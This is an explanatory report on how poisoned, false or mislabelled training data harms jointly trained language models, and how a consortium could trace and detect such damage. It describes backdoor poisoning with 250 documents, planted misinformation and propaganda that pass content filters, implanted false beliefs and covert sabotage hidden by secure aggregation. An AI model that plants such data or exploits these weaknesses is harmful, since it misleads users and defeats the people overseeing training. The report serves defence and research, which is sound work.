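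The withdrawn claim failed because the original test compared the correct solution with only one wrong solution. If a model has learned several different wrong solutions, its probability is split among them, so the correct solution can be more likely than each of them and still have less than half of the total probability. Multiple-choice benchmarks make the same kind of comparison, so they can also overstate the ability of a model that has learned many conflicting errors.

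### Medical misinformation in the training data

The best-known measurement of how false facts in pretraining data affect a model comes from medicine. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Nature Medicine, 2025). According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, replaced some of the text on these topics with misinformation written by another language model, and trained models on the altered copies.

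Replacing 0.001 per cent of a model's training tokens with misinformation was enough to make it more likely to spread medical errors. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the team, which replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation and reports a 4.8 per cent increase in harmful content. That could mean 4.8 more harmful answers in every hundred, or 4.8 per cent more than an unaltered model gives. If the unaltered model gave ten harmful answers in a hundred, the total would rise to 14.8 on the first reading and about 10.5 on the second. TechSpot reports that over 7 per cent of answers contained incorrect information at this level of misinformation, but without the rate for an unaltered model, we can't tell how much of that the misinformation caused.

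On five standard medical benchmarks, the altered models did about as well as the unaltered ones. NYU Langone, the team's hospital, calls this unexpected. There are two possible explanations, both of them inferences. Medical benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice exams, and the arithmetic above suggests that the right option can remain the most likely one while the model's free-text answers get worse. These exams also cover the whole of medicine, so few of their questions would involve vaccines.

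A joint project that investigates only after benchmark scores fall would miss this kind of damage. It would need specialists to check the model's answers on each important subject, or a way to automate the checking. Alber and colleagues automated it by comparing the model's output with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. This caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that were justified, was 85.7 per cent, which implies that about one alarm in five was false. The method depends on a trusted database. Medicine has several, but if one project member holds nearly all the records on a subject, there may be nothing independent to compare the answers with.

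The headline of Tangermann's article describes the whole model as compromised, which is too strong for a model that still passes its exams. The figure of 0.001 per cent, however, may make the dose sound too small, because it is a share of all the training data, while the effect of vaccine misinformation depends on its share of the text about vaccines. If, hypothetically, text about vaccines made up 0.01 per cent of The Pile, a tenth of it would have been false. The share within the affected domain is therefore the more useful measure for a jointly trained model.

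According to TechSpot, models trained on larger doses of wrong data also produced more harmful content on medical topics that the team had not targeted. Covert sabotage of one narrow subject might therefore show up in answers on neighbouring ones.

### Whether 250 documents would be enough

The 250-document figure mentioned earlier comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents and worked with 250, whatever the size of the model. Those 250 documents were 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter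 model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest one, but the extra clean text in the larger model's training data hardly weakened the effect.

Unlike a backdoor, a false fact has to compete with correct documents, so the same may not hold for false facts. If it did, a member with a tiny domain share could damage a joint model's knowledge of chemistry. The formula w / (w + c) shows how much this competition could matter. For a backdoor, the number of correct documents, c, stays at zero however large the corpus grows. On a point of chemistry, 250 wrong documents would produce the wrong answer 96 per cent of the time against 10 correct documents, but only 1 per cent of the time against 25,000.

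A skill also consists of many facts and methods. If each question on a chemistry benchmark tests a different fact, documents that make the model get one fact wrong affect only one question. To lower the score by five percentage points on a 1,000-question benchmark, false documents would have to outnumber correct ones on 50 separate facts. A single false rule that applied to many questions could do more damage, but it would also contradict more of the correct documents.

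*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that is closer to the case of a false claim because it involved no trigger. The team trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included a small amount of planted text favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then measured how often each model gave a statement favouring the first company a higher probability than the same statement with the names swapped.

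Graf and colleagues give the planted text as a share of the training data, which can be converted to a token count because each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The 709-million-parameter model with 0.001 per cent planted text trained on about 284,000 planted tokens, and its preference shifted by 11.1 percentage points. The 65-million-parameter model with 0.01 per cent trained on about 260,000, and its preference shifted by 9.5 points. So a similar amount of planted text had a similar effect, even though the larger model trained on eleven times as much text. The match isn't always this close. About 600,000 planted tokens shifted the 150-million-parameter model's preference by 16 points, while about 520,000 shifted the largest model's by only 11.

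Even without a trigger, the amount of planted text can therefore matter more than its share of the training data, at least where little other text contradicts it. Few web pages compare Citroën with Renault point by point, and those that do have no correct answer to agree on. Little text would contradict a planted claim about an alloy that only two laboratories study, unlike one about textbook chemistry. Neither team varied the number of documents that contradicted the planted ones, which is what a joint project would most need measured. Research on poisoning has mostly grown out of work on triggers, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) treats an attack without a trigger as a special case.

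### False facts added after the main training

In the experiments described so far, the models were trained on right and wrong text together. Data contributed to a later stage reaches a model that has already learned the subject. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that such data can often override what the model learned earlier. The researchers, several of whom work at or with Anthropic, wanted to know whether developers could, for safety purposes, control what a model treats as true. For each of 24 false claims, they took a finished 70-billion-parameter model from Meta and trained it further on 40,000 artificial documents supporting the claim, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

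A model trained on the false claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the wrong temperature when it wrote recipes or code for a smart oven. Models generally kept to their false claims when a prompt warned them that they had just been trained on something false, and they defended the claims when a second model pointed out contradictions. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. In one case, a model's reasoning mentioned that 350°F was the common advice, but the model still chose 450°F.

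Training implanted claims that contradicted basic science less firmly. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Slocum and colleagues also trained a detector on the internal activity of a smaller model, and it distinguished most of the false claims from true ones. The claims it missed were about invented recent events. This is encouraging for technical subjects, but the detector can only be applied to statements that someone thinks to test.

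Half of the documents in this extra training supported a single false claim, so a reviewer who opened a few would have noticed it. The experiment is good evidence that a false lesson can last once a model has learned it, but much weaker evidence about whether a member could teach one with a small part of a mixed data set.

In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues inserted false biomedical statements into a model by directly changing about 1.1 per cent of its weights. They tested the method on 1,025 statements, and the model's performance on other tasks held up. The method requires access to the weights, and they distinguish it from data poisoning. For comparison, they also trained models on the false statements, which is the nearest equivalent to an attack through data. This training worked less well and disturbed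 unrelated answers more, so an attack by a member that supplies only documents would probably be less precise.

A member that returns model updates is closer to the position Han and colleagues studied, but they did not test whether their edits would survive merging with other members' updates. The edits may also be shallower than they look. Han and colleagues report that their false statements carried over to reworded questions and related topics, but when Slocum and colleagues tried another method of editing weights, it often changed one consequence of a fact and left the others unchanged.

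### Wrong labels in cyber defence

In cyber defence, researchers have measured accidental errors in training data. They train detectors to decide whether a function, a short unit of a computer program, contains a security flaw. There are too many training examples to label by hand, so dataset builders often take a past security fix and label every function it changed as vulnerable. But programmers frequently change unrelated functions in the same fix, and these get the label too.

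In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023), Roland Croft, Ali Babar and Mehdi Kholoosi checked several widely used datasets. In those drawn from real software, between 20 and 71 per cent of the "vulnerable" labels were wrong. Many examples were also duplicates, so the same code could appear in both the training and test data. They found that such faults could prevent a vulnerability detector from learning properly or inflate its scores.

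Yangruibo Ding and colleagues then introduced PrimeVul, a collection with more accurate labels, in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024). A model with 7 billion parameters had an F1 score of 68 per cent on an older collection, BigVul, but only 3 per cent on PrimeVul. Wrong labels cannot explain the whole difference, because PrimeVul also removed duplicates and used newer code for testing than for training. Niklas Risse and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2025). In almost every case they examined, nobody could decide whether a function was vulnerable without seeing the code around it. Labelling such functions more carefully in isolation would not solve the problem.

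These errors mostly come from one labelling rule, so they are closer to Krestnikov's consistent errors than to the random ones. A detector may learn only to recognise the sort of code that security fixes touch, and it would score well for this on a test set labelled by the same rule. A member that supplied both training and test data labelled this way could therefore raise the joint model's score without making it better at finding flaws, perhaps without knowing it. The other members would have to relabel a sample themselves to find out.

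### Filtering and later training

Some altered data has passed content filters in published experiments. Graf and colleagues estimated how often comments planted on ordinary websites would do so, using copies of web pages to avoid posting on real sites. Comment sections appeared on 3.4 per cent of the pages they scanned. The software that extracts a page's main text kept the planted comment 71.9 per cent of the time, and 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages passed the filters. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of about 0.13 per cent that a planted comment reaches the training data.

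Most of this protection comes from steps that a member of a joint project doesn't face, since it delivers its documents directly. Only the last step would apply. The filters at that step check such things as length, repetition, language and general quality, but not whether a statement is true. They passed 5.5 per cent of pages with planted comments, not much less than the 7.2 per cent of pages with their original comments. A well-edited journal article with a wrong constant would be far more likely to pass than a page of comments.

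Some developers use a language model to rewrite documents before training on them. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed planted text that looked unnatural, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived. A rewriting model may well keep a plausible error and only improve its wording.

Training after the main stage gave more protection. Graf and colleagues then trained their models on ordinary examples of conversation and safe behaviour, with no planted text. The table shows the shift towards the favoured company, compared with a clean model of the same size, when planted text made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data.

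| Parameters | Shift after pretraining, in points | Shift after further training, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. With less planted text, the largest model shifted by 11 to 19 points after pretraining, and 2 to 3 points remained at the end. If the trend continued, a frontier-scale model would keep very little, but the largest model here had only 1.3 billion parameters, far below that scale. A preference between two car makers may also be easier to shift than a technical fact that the model has learned in many contexts.

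Other experiments are less reassuring. TechSpot reports that prompt engineering and instruction tuning did not undo the damage in the medical study. Xing and colleagues found that a large amount of ordinary instruction data did not restore a model trained on junk data. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly, at a rate that depended on how the bad examples were spread through the training data. These studies measured different things in different models, so they don't establish a single rate at which the effects of bad data fade.

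The content of the later data probably matters as much as its quantity. General conversation rarely mentions the distance to a star or the product of a reaction, so training on it does little to change the model's answers about either. A training stage on selected data could correct wrong answers directly, as long as the documents on that subject don't come mainly from the member that supplied the wrong data.

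## Recording and separating contributions before training

Nobody can tell from a finished model's weights what it learned from each member's data, so a joint project has to prepare before training starts if its members want to trace a fault later. The project needs a signed record of what each member delivered, a central decision on how much training data to include on each subject, and a small-scale trial of each contribution. During training, it has to log when each document is used and save checkpoints. Some designs also keep the contributions separate, either inside the model or in its version history.

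### What the provenance record has to contain

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on protecting AI data (ASD's ACSC, 2025). It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their own operations, but its advice on provenance records suits a joint project well. The supplier digitally signs the original data so that any later alteration can be detected. Anyone who changes the data signs the new version, which the database stores as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. This creates an append-only ledger in which no single party can alter data unnoticed. Before each training run, the operators check the database's certificate. If the check fails, they abort the run and audit the whole database.

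Such a ledger can clear a member as well as implicate one. Suppose the chemistry archive described earlier reaches the model with garbled equations. The university's scanning software may have damaged them, or the consortium's own staff may have done so while converting the files. A signed original and a signed entry for each change let anyone compare the versions and see where the damage began.

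The record should cover the files themselves, not only their web addresses. ASD's ACSC warns that many public data sets point to pages on expired domains. Anyone who buys those domains can change what later users download, in some cases for as little as $60. The remedy is to store a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file) for each item and discard any download that doesn't match.

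None of this shows that a document is correct. If a member signs a star catalogue full of wrong distances, the signature is still valid.

To trace a fault, the project also has to record how the training run uses the data. Training programs shuffle documents, drop some and repeat others, so a list of deliveries doesn't show which documents the model was trained on at a given moment. The project has to save the final order, or the software version and random seed that would reproduce it. The AI Alliance reports that Hector Liu of the K2 model project argued at Tapestry's Paris workshop that developers must be able to connect checkpoints and model behaviour to training data, in case a government later wants to audit a body of text or remove its influence.

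A project that finds a skill declined between two checkpoints can use that log to list the documents the model saw in between. In a well-shuffled run, this narrows the search only partly, because every interval contains some of every contributor's data. The method works better in the later stages of training, which use fewer data sets, and in federated projects, where updates arrive one at a time.

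The cost of storing checkpoints is modest. To resume training from one, the project needs both the weights and the optimiser's running averages, which together take up about 12 bytes per parameter in a common set-up. That is 84 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters and 4.8 terabytes for one with 400 billion.

### Fixing subject weights centrally

Fixed weights stop one member's bulk deliveries from crowding out another subject, but somebody has to choose them. *Olmix* (2026) describes the method behind Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. The developers divide the data into m domains and draw up a set of random mixtures, in a number proportional to m. They train a very small model on each mixture, with as few as 15 million parameters, and test it on a range of tasks. Then they fit a curve for each task i,

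predicted result = c_i + exp(A_i · p),

where p is the list of domain proportions, c_i is a constant and the numbers in A_i express how strongly each domain affects the task. Finally, they search for the proportions with the best predicted results overall. The calculation includes a limit on repetition and a penalty for straying from the natural proportions, meaning those the domains would have if the developers simply pooled everything.

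A joint project would have to adapt that penalty. If a member delivers a very large amount of text, the natural proportions shift towards that text, and the penalty then pulls the chosen weights towards it too. The project could avoid this by measuring the penalty from proportions it set before any deliveries arrived. Gu and colleagues found that small models miss rare facts, so trials with 15-million-parameter models could give too little weight to the specialised archives that members bring.

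The number of trial models grows with the number of domains. If ten members each had data on twenty subjects, treating each member's data on each subject as a separate domain would make 200 domains. The project could instead set one weight per subject and divide that weight among the members by a fixed rule.

### Trial runs before admission

A trial run is a direct test of whether a contribution helps. Meta's developers used one for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). They took a half-trained model with 8 billion parameters and continued its training on 40 billion tokens, with 30 per cent from the new data set and the rest from their usual mixture. Ai2 introduced a smaller version with OLMo 2, and *Olmo 3* (2025) sets out the recipe in its present form. Adapted to a joint project, it would go like this:

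1. Take a checkpoint from a partly trained model.
2. Draw a random sample from the contribution. *Olmo 3*'s developers use 5 billion tokens. The project should draw the sample itself from the signed delivery, so that what it tests is what it will train on.
3. Mix the sample with 5 billion tokens of ordinary web text and continue training on the mixture, gradually reducing the size of the weight adjustments to zero.
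4. Go back to the same checkpoint and repeat the run with trusted data in place of the sample.
5. Give both models the same tests and compare their scores.

The second run is necessary because extra training changes the scores whatever data is used. *KletterMix* (2026), which tests a German data set on an Olmo 3 checkpoint, reports the checkpoint's scores before extra training only for reference. It measures the effect of the new data against a run that had the same extra training without that data. With 20 per cent German data, the average score on four German tasks was 4.5 points higher than with none.

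The choice of trusted data matters even more. *Olmo 3*'s comparison run uses only web text, which suits a developer who wants to know whether a chemistry data set is worth having. It suits a joint project less well, because a chemistry archive with many errors would probably still teach more chemistry than general web pages do, and so would pass. The comparison should therefore use sound data on the same subject. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) comes closer, because its developers tested their data sets for mathematics, code, medicine and science alongside the best existing collections in those fields.

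Published trials differ a good deal in size and in how concentrated the new data is:

| Trial | Tokens of extra training | Share of new data | Comparison run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | 10 billion | 50% | Web text only |
| *KletterMix*, larger model | about 12 billion | 5, 10, 15 and 20% | Same run with 0% |
| *Essential-Web v1.0* | 80 billion | 100% | Original mixture |

A contribution that will be 1 per cent of the final mixture makes up half of the *Olmo 3* trial, so any harm it does should be easier to see. Testing several shares, as *KletterMix* does, helps distinguish harm from chance, because a steady fall in scores as the share rises is less likely to be due to chance than a single low score.

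Trial length can also affect how valuable a data source appears. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) reports trials at six lengths from 2.1 billion to 75 billion tokens, with about 10 per cent new data, to estimate how a source's value changes with more computing power. The researchers ran most of these trials only once to save computing power. A developer choosing between promising sources can accept single runs, but a project that might reject a member's data needs repeats, because two runs on identical data can give different scores.

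Small test sets also add uncertainty. In *KletterMix*'s trials with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, one of the four tasks had only 100 questions, so the score on that task has a sampling error of four or five points. The model's average score rose 1.1 points from the starting checkpoint after training on the new data and fell 0.7 points after training on a rival German collection. A project should be slow to reject the rival collection over a difference of that size.

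Repeating one trial takes little compute, but the total grows with the number of contributions. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model had trained on 4 trillion tokens before its final stage, so a trial of 10 billion tokens uses about a quarter of one per cent as many. Testing forty contributions three times each would bring the total to 30 per cent, before counting the comparison runs. The repeats could also be useful in the final stage. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that averaging the weights of three models trained on the same data in different orders did as well as or better than any one of them.

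A trial catches only what its tests measure. The medical misinformation described earlier might well have passed a trial that relied on exams, so the project also needs someone other than the contributor to supply questions that require written answers. A trial of one contribution also can't reveal a problem that arises only when several are combined, such as three members' incident archives that all leave out network intrusions. Ai2 addresses this with what *Olmo 3* calls integration tests. After enough small trials, the developers run the whole later stage on a candidate mixture of 100 billion tokens, then check both the resulting model and how well it responds to post-training.

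### FlexOlmo and separate modules

Ordinary training blends all the data into one set of weights. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, describe a model that keeps each owner's contribution in a part of its own. The design is a mixture of experts. Each layer of a language model normally contains an attention part, which relates the words of a text to one another, and a feedforward network, which then processes each token separately. In FlexOlmo, each layer has several feedforward networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. If x is the layer's input for a token, M_i is expert i and r(x)_i is the router's score for that expert, the output is

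y = Σ softmax(r(x)_i) · M_i(x),

summed over the experts with the highest scores. (Softmax turns the scores into positive weights.)

It is hard to get experts to work together when their owners never share data. Each owner starts with the same public model and makes a second copy of its feedforward networks to serve as a new expert. The owner trains only this copy and its own row of the router. The original experts and the attention layers stay frozen, so every new expert learns to work alongside the same public one. The router row starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents. To assemble the full model, the developers put the experts side by side and stack the router rows. They can then tune the router briefly on public text that resembles the private data.

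For the test, Shi and colleagues trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. They added seven experts, each trained on 50 billion tokens of one kind of text, such as news, code or academic papers. The assembled model had 37 billion parameters and used 20 billion of them for each token. The table compares some of its scores with those of separate models trained further on only the most relevant data.

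| Test | Public model | Separate specialist model | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| Scientific literature | 48.1 | 52.0 | 54.3 |

The average score across all the tests rose from 42.4 to 52.4, or by 24 per cent. Shi and colleagues claim 41 per cent, but that doesn't follow from the averages they print. A smaller version with four experts improved by 30 per cent. The best earlier method of combining separately trained models averaged 47.6.

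Keeping the data apart can lower a model's performance and increase the computation needed to run it. In the smaller version, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together averaged 51.5 with twice the computing power. With equal computing power, and so half the data, the ordinary model averaged 46.3. A version of FlexOlmo with three experts needed 2.5 times as much computation to produce an answer as an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model.

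In return, the project can remove a contribution without retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but barely changed on other tasks. A joint project could remove a suspect module in the same way and repeat the chemistry tests the same day. If the score rose, that would be strong evidence that the module had been lowering it.

Nobody has reported testing this with a deliberately bad module, but the published scores give some indication of what might happen. The model trained further on Reddit posts scored 8.6 for poetry on its own, yet FlexOlmo did well at poetry with a Reddit expert included, apparently because the router sent the poems to other experts. That protection would be weaker against an expert trained on bad data in its own subject. The router tends to send chemistry questions to whichever expert trained on chemistry, so an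 expert that has learned incorrect chemistry is still the one most likely to receive them. Its owner also trained the router row that directs those questions to it.

The modules also share a base, the public model. If the fault lies in that model's data, removing members' modules one after another won't fix it, and the results might even suggest that every member is innocent. Repairing the base would probably mean retraining all the experts too, since each was trained to work with the old one. The router also often uses the public expert alongside a specialist, in combinations that vary by layer, so the routing pattern alone doesn't show which data produced an answer.

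Ai2's *Introducing FlexOlmo* presents the owner's right to deactivate its data at any time as a benefit, and it is one for a hospital or a newspaper. But in a joint model, a member that contributed a large share of the data in a domain can take a skill away from everyone else by leaving. The members would have to agree on notice periods or keep other data on the subject in reserve.

### DebugLM and source labels

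A project that can't afford separate modules might train the model to report where its answers come from. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, give each data set a label and show the model every training example in two forms. One is the ordinary question and answer. In the other, a special marker comes before the question and the data set's label follows the answer. Training minimises

L = L_standard + β · L_debug,

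where the two terms are the prediction errors on the two forms and β sets how much the second counts. Afterwards, developers who put the marker in front of a question get an answer with a label, and ordinary users get only the answer. Technically the marker is a backdoor trigger, which the developers have installed for their own use.

Mo and colleagues tested the method on two models with 8 billion parameters each, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. They fine-tuned each model on four data sets, including medical questions and facts about invented authors, and then used reinforcement learning on a fifth, which contained questions about hazardous knowledge. The label was right for 95.9 per cent of new questions with one model and 95.7 per cent with the other. Accuracy was lowest, at about 85 per cent, on a data set of common misconceptions.

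Those figures are less impressive than they look, because a separate classifier with only 1 billion parameters scored 98.0 and 98.6 per cent by guessing the source from the finished answers. The five data sets were evidently easy to tell apart by subject or style. Two members' chemistry archives would be much more alike. DebugLM had a clearer advantage when the answers were single letters, which gave outside methods almost no information about the source. It also did better than text-matching methods when the labels stood for 199 individual authors, a task closer to separating similar contributions.

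In another experiment, the researchers asked the models questions that needed facts from two sources. They drew ten answers to each question and counted a success if both correct labels appeared anywhere among them. The models succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. This standard is generous because it does not penalise extra, wrong labels, which would be false accusations in a joint project. The models also gave acceptable answers to only 30 and 21 per cent of these questions, so they could label the sources of a subject correctly while getting the subject itself wrong.

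That limits what a label can prove. Mo and colleagues count a label as correct if it matches the data set that the question came from, which doesn't establish that the data set caused the answer. If a model gives the wrong product for a reaction and labels the answer as coming from the Dutch archive, the error may have come from the archive's data. But the model may also have chosen that label because it saw most of its chemistry there, while the error came from other data or from a guess. A label is therefore a good reason to examine an archive, but weak grounds for blaming its owner.

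Developers have to add the labels during training, and the second form of each example roughly doubles the work. The published tests cover only post-training, and Mo and colleagues leave open whether the method would scale to millions of overlapping sources. They also warn that someone could fine-tune a model to give false labels. A member that returns weight updates has the access to do this, so a project should check the labels again after each merge.

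DebugLM can also make the model refuse questions linked to a chosen source. In tests, the model refused nearly all of those questions and hardly any others. For a joint model, this could be a useful stopgap during an investigation. It would keep users from getting chemistry answers based on the suspect source, but it wouldn't give them correct answers instead.

### Tapestry and the withdrawal of updates

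Project Tapestry's planners modeled the project on open-source software development, in which outsiders propose changes, maintainers review them before merging, and a version history lets anyone undo a change later. At the Paris workshop, Dean Wampler, the AI Alliance's architecture co-lead, proposed the same arrangement for weight updates, with a versioned history, review rights like those of a software maintainer, and the ability to roll back single updates.

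The comparison fails at the review step because a programmer can read a change to a program, but an update to a language model is a list of billions of numbers. In practice, a reviewer would have to add the update to a copy of the base model and test it. This amounts to a trial run for which the member has already done the training, and choosing the tests is again the hard part. In Milestone Zero, the AI Alliance found that training on culturally grounded data changed how a model answered surveys about values without significantly changing its behaviour in open-ended use, so a reviewer who used only the survey would have misjudged that update.

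Rollback works cleanly only for the most recent merge, because each update depends on the ones before it. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0, and each member moves it halfway from its current value to the value that suits that member's data. Member A's data favours 8, so A adds 4. Member B's data favours 6, so B then adds 1, moving the weight from 4 to 5. If the project discovers that A's data was bad and subtracts A's 4, the weight becomes 1. But if A had never taken part, B would have moved the weight from 0 to 3. B's update was small only because A had already moved the weight in the same direction.

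Real updates contain billions of weights that affect one another, so the mismatch is harder to predict and grows with each later update. The dependable remedy is to return to the checkpoint before A's merge and repeat the training from there without A. If A's bad update came in the fifth of twenty rounds, this means repeating fifteen rounds and most of round five. The other members would also need to still have their data and be willing to repeat the computation. FlexOlmo avoids this problem because each expert trains independently of the others.

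A project is less likely to need such an expensive repeat if reviewers test each update before it is merged. This is hard to combine with frequent merging, which gave a better model in Milestone Zero, because frequent merging leaves less time for review and soon adds later updates on top of each one. The published results from Milestone Zero don't include tests of review or rollback.

### Hiding updates and tracing them

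Members who keep their data local often want to hide their updates too, because an update can reveal something about the data behind it. In the AI Alliance's *the week ai sovereignty became an engineering discipline*, Wampler named memorisation of private data as one of Tapestry's hard problems. Even FlexOlmo reveals a little of its training data. When Shi and colleagues prompted it with the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, it completed 0.7 per cent of them almost word for word, compared with 0.1 per cent for a model that had never seen that data.

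Secure aggregation, which the AI Alliance's security work group has on its list, would hide the updates. In a common version, each pair of members agrees on a set of random numbers, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. With three members whose updates are a, b and c, the centre receives

a + r + s, b − r + t and c − s − t.

Each member's masked update looks like noise, but the random numbers cancel in the total, which is the sum of the three real updates, a + b + c. The centre can merge the total, but it can't review or roll back an individual update. If the total makes the model worse at chemistry, all three members are under suspicion, and the innocent ones have no easy way to clear themselves.

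The work group also lists differential privacy, which limits how much any one item can affect the result and adds random noise to mask the remaining effect. Developers usually apply it to single training examples. Applying it to whole updates would limit the harm one member could do, but it would also obscure the evidence of who did it. The noise needed to hide one participant is small relative to the combined update from thousands, but in a consortium of four sites it could drown out most of what they had learned.

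ASD's ACSC recommends keeping a ledger to find the source of maliciously modified data. For decentralised training, it also recommends secure multi-party computation, a family of methods for computing a joint result without revealing the inputs. These recommendations partly conflict, because a project that hides its members' updates in this way can record who took part in each round but not what each member contributed to the result.

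Some compromises would partly protect members' data while still allowing some tracing. In FlexOlmo, each data owner can apply differential privacy while training its own module, which gives the data some protection and leaves the module with a known owner. Members could also mask their updates in groups of five, so that a fault could at least be traced to one group. A sealed processor, of the kind ASD's ACSC recommends for sensitive data, could instead unmask each update, run the agreed tests and release only the scores. Everyone would then have to trust the processor's manufacturer, which some states would find harder than trusting the other members.

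The easiest option may be for each member to keep a copy of every update and file its hash with the consortium before masking the update. If a fault turned up, an agreed investigator could ask for the copies and check them against the hashes. A matching hash would prove that the member hadn't altered the copy since filing the hash, but it would take further cryptographic proof to show that the member had masked and sent that same update. The members would have to set this up before the first merge, because nobody can separate the updates afterwards without the copies or the random numbers used for masking.

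## Deciding whether a benchmark drop is real

Signed records and trial runs are of little use unless somebody notices that the finished model is weak in some subject. Banerjee and Aarne describe attacks that lower a model's abilities as "relatively straightforward to detect through performance monitoring and capability benchmarks", but they give no measurements to support this. In his newsletter, Banerjee says only that such attacks are "somewhat easier to detect".

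The claim holds when the loss is large, the project tests the skill in question, and it has a sound estimate of what the model should have scored. If a model that used to answer 80 per cent of chemistry questions correctly now answers 50 per cent, the drop is clear without a statistical test. But most bad contributions would do far less damage. In the worked example of domain share, a member that supplied three-fifths of the data on a subject, all of it worthless, lowered the model's score by about two points.

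Monitoring during training is also better at catching direct tampering with the weights, which makes the prediction error jump, than at catching bad data. If a bad contribution has been in the mixture since the first day, the error falls smoothly, only a little more slowly than it otherwise would, and every saved checkpoint comes from a model trained on that contribution.

### Choosing the baseline

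To judge whether a score is low, the project needs to compare it with another score, such as the previous model's, one forecast from smaller training runs, or that of a reference model trained on trusted data.

The previous model is the easiest baseline because it already exists and can be run on the same test. But a new model is usually larger and trained on more data, so it should score higher. If the old model scored 60 in materials science, and the new one scores 64 because of a bad archive when it would have scored 70 with sound data, the project would see a four-point gain, and people rarely investigate gains. The overall average wouldn't reveal the problem either, since a score 6 points too low in one of forty subjects lowers the average by only 0.15. A project's first model, such as the one Tapestry plans, has no predecessor to compare it with.

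Developers sometimes release a model that is better overall after trying to hold back its ability in one subject. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6 across a range of benchmarks, and that it had experimented during training with ways to selectively reduce the model's cyber abilities. Anthropic did this for safety and announced it. According to The Decoder, the score on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1 to 80.6 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the headline results would have had no reason to ask about cyber defence, though the case doesn't show how well the reduction worked.

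A forecast avoids the problem of rising expectations. To make one, developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their scores and extend it to the size of the large model. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by using models of up to 1 billion parameters to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. The errors below are percentages of the large model's true result.

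| Test | Forecast error for the usual score | Forecast error for bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 30 tests | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| MMLU (general and academic knowledge) | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 38.6% | 5.9% |

If the true score in school mathematics were 60, an error of 38.6 per cent would be about 23 points, so a forecast like this couldn't reveal a four-point loss. Small models get most of these questions wrong, so their scores provide little information for fitting the curve.

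The forecasts are much better for bits per byte, which measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, divided by the answer's length. This measure changes gradually even while the model still gets the question wrong, and it should also change when the model learns false facts that leave its multiple-choice score unchanged. If 40 per cent of the documents on some point are wrong and the model reproduces that proportion, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, which adds log₂(1/0.6), or about 0.74 bits, for that answer before dividing by its length.

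A forecast can also miss the damage from a bad contribution. If the small models train on the same mixture as the large one, the forecast already includes that damage, and the large model could match the forecast and still be worse than it should be. The small runs therefore need trusted data in place of the contributions under examination.

The best comparison is a reference run, which trains a second model of the same size for the same length of time on data the project trusts. The experiments that filtered out weapons material had such a control. A full-scale reference run doubles the cost of training, so most projects could afford one only for the last stage or for small models. Small models can miss rare facts. The project may also have no trusted data on some subjects, such as a type of reactor that only one country runs.

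### A four-point fall on 500 questions

Suppose, as an illustration, that the old model answered 70 per cent of 500 questions on cyber defence correctly and the new one answers 66 per cent. The examiners could have chosen a different 500 questions, and both scores would then have come out slightly differently. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance differences. For a model that gets a fraction p of n questions right, it is

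√(p(1 − p)/n),

which gives about 2 points for each model. If the two results were independent, as though each model had sat a different exam, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.70 × 0.30/500 + 0.66 × 0.34/500) = 0.029,

or 2.9 points. The fall is then about 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide, in one direction or the other, about one time in six.

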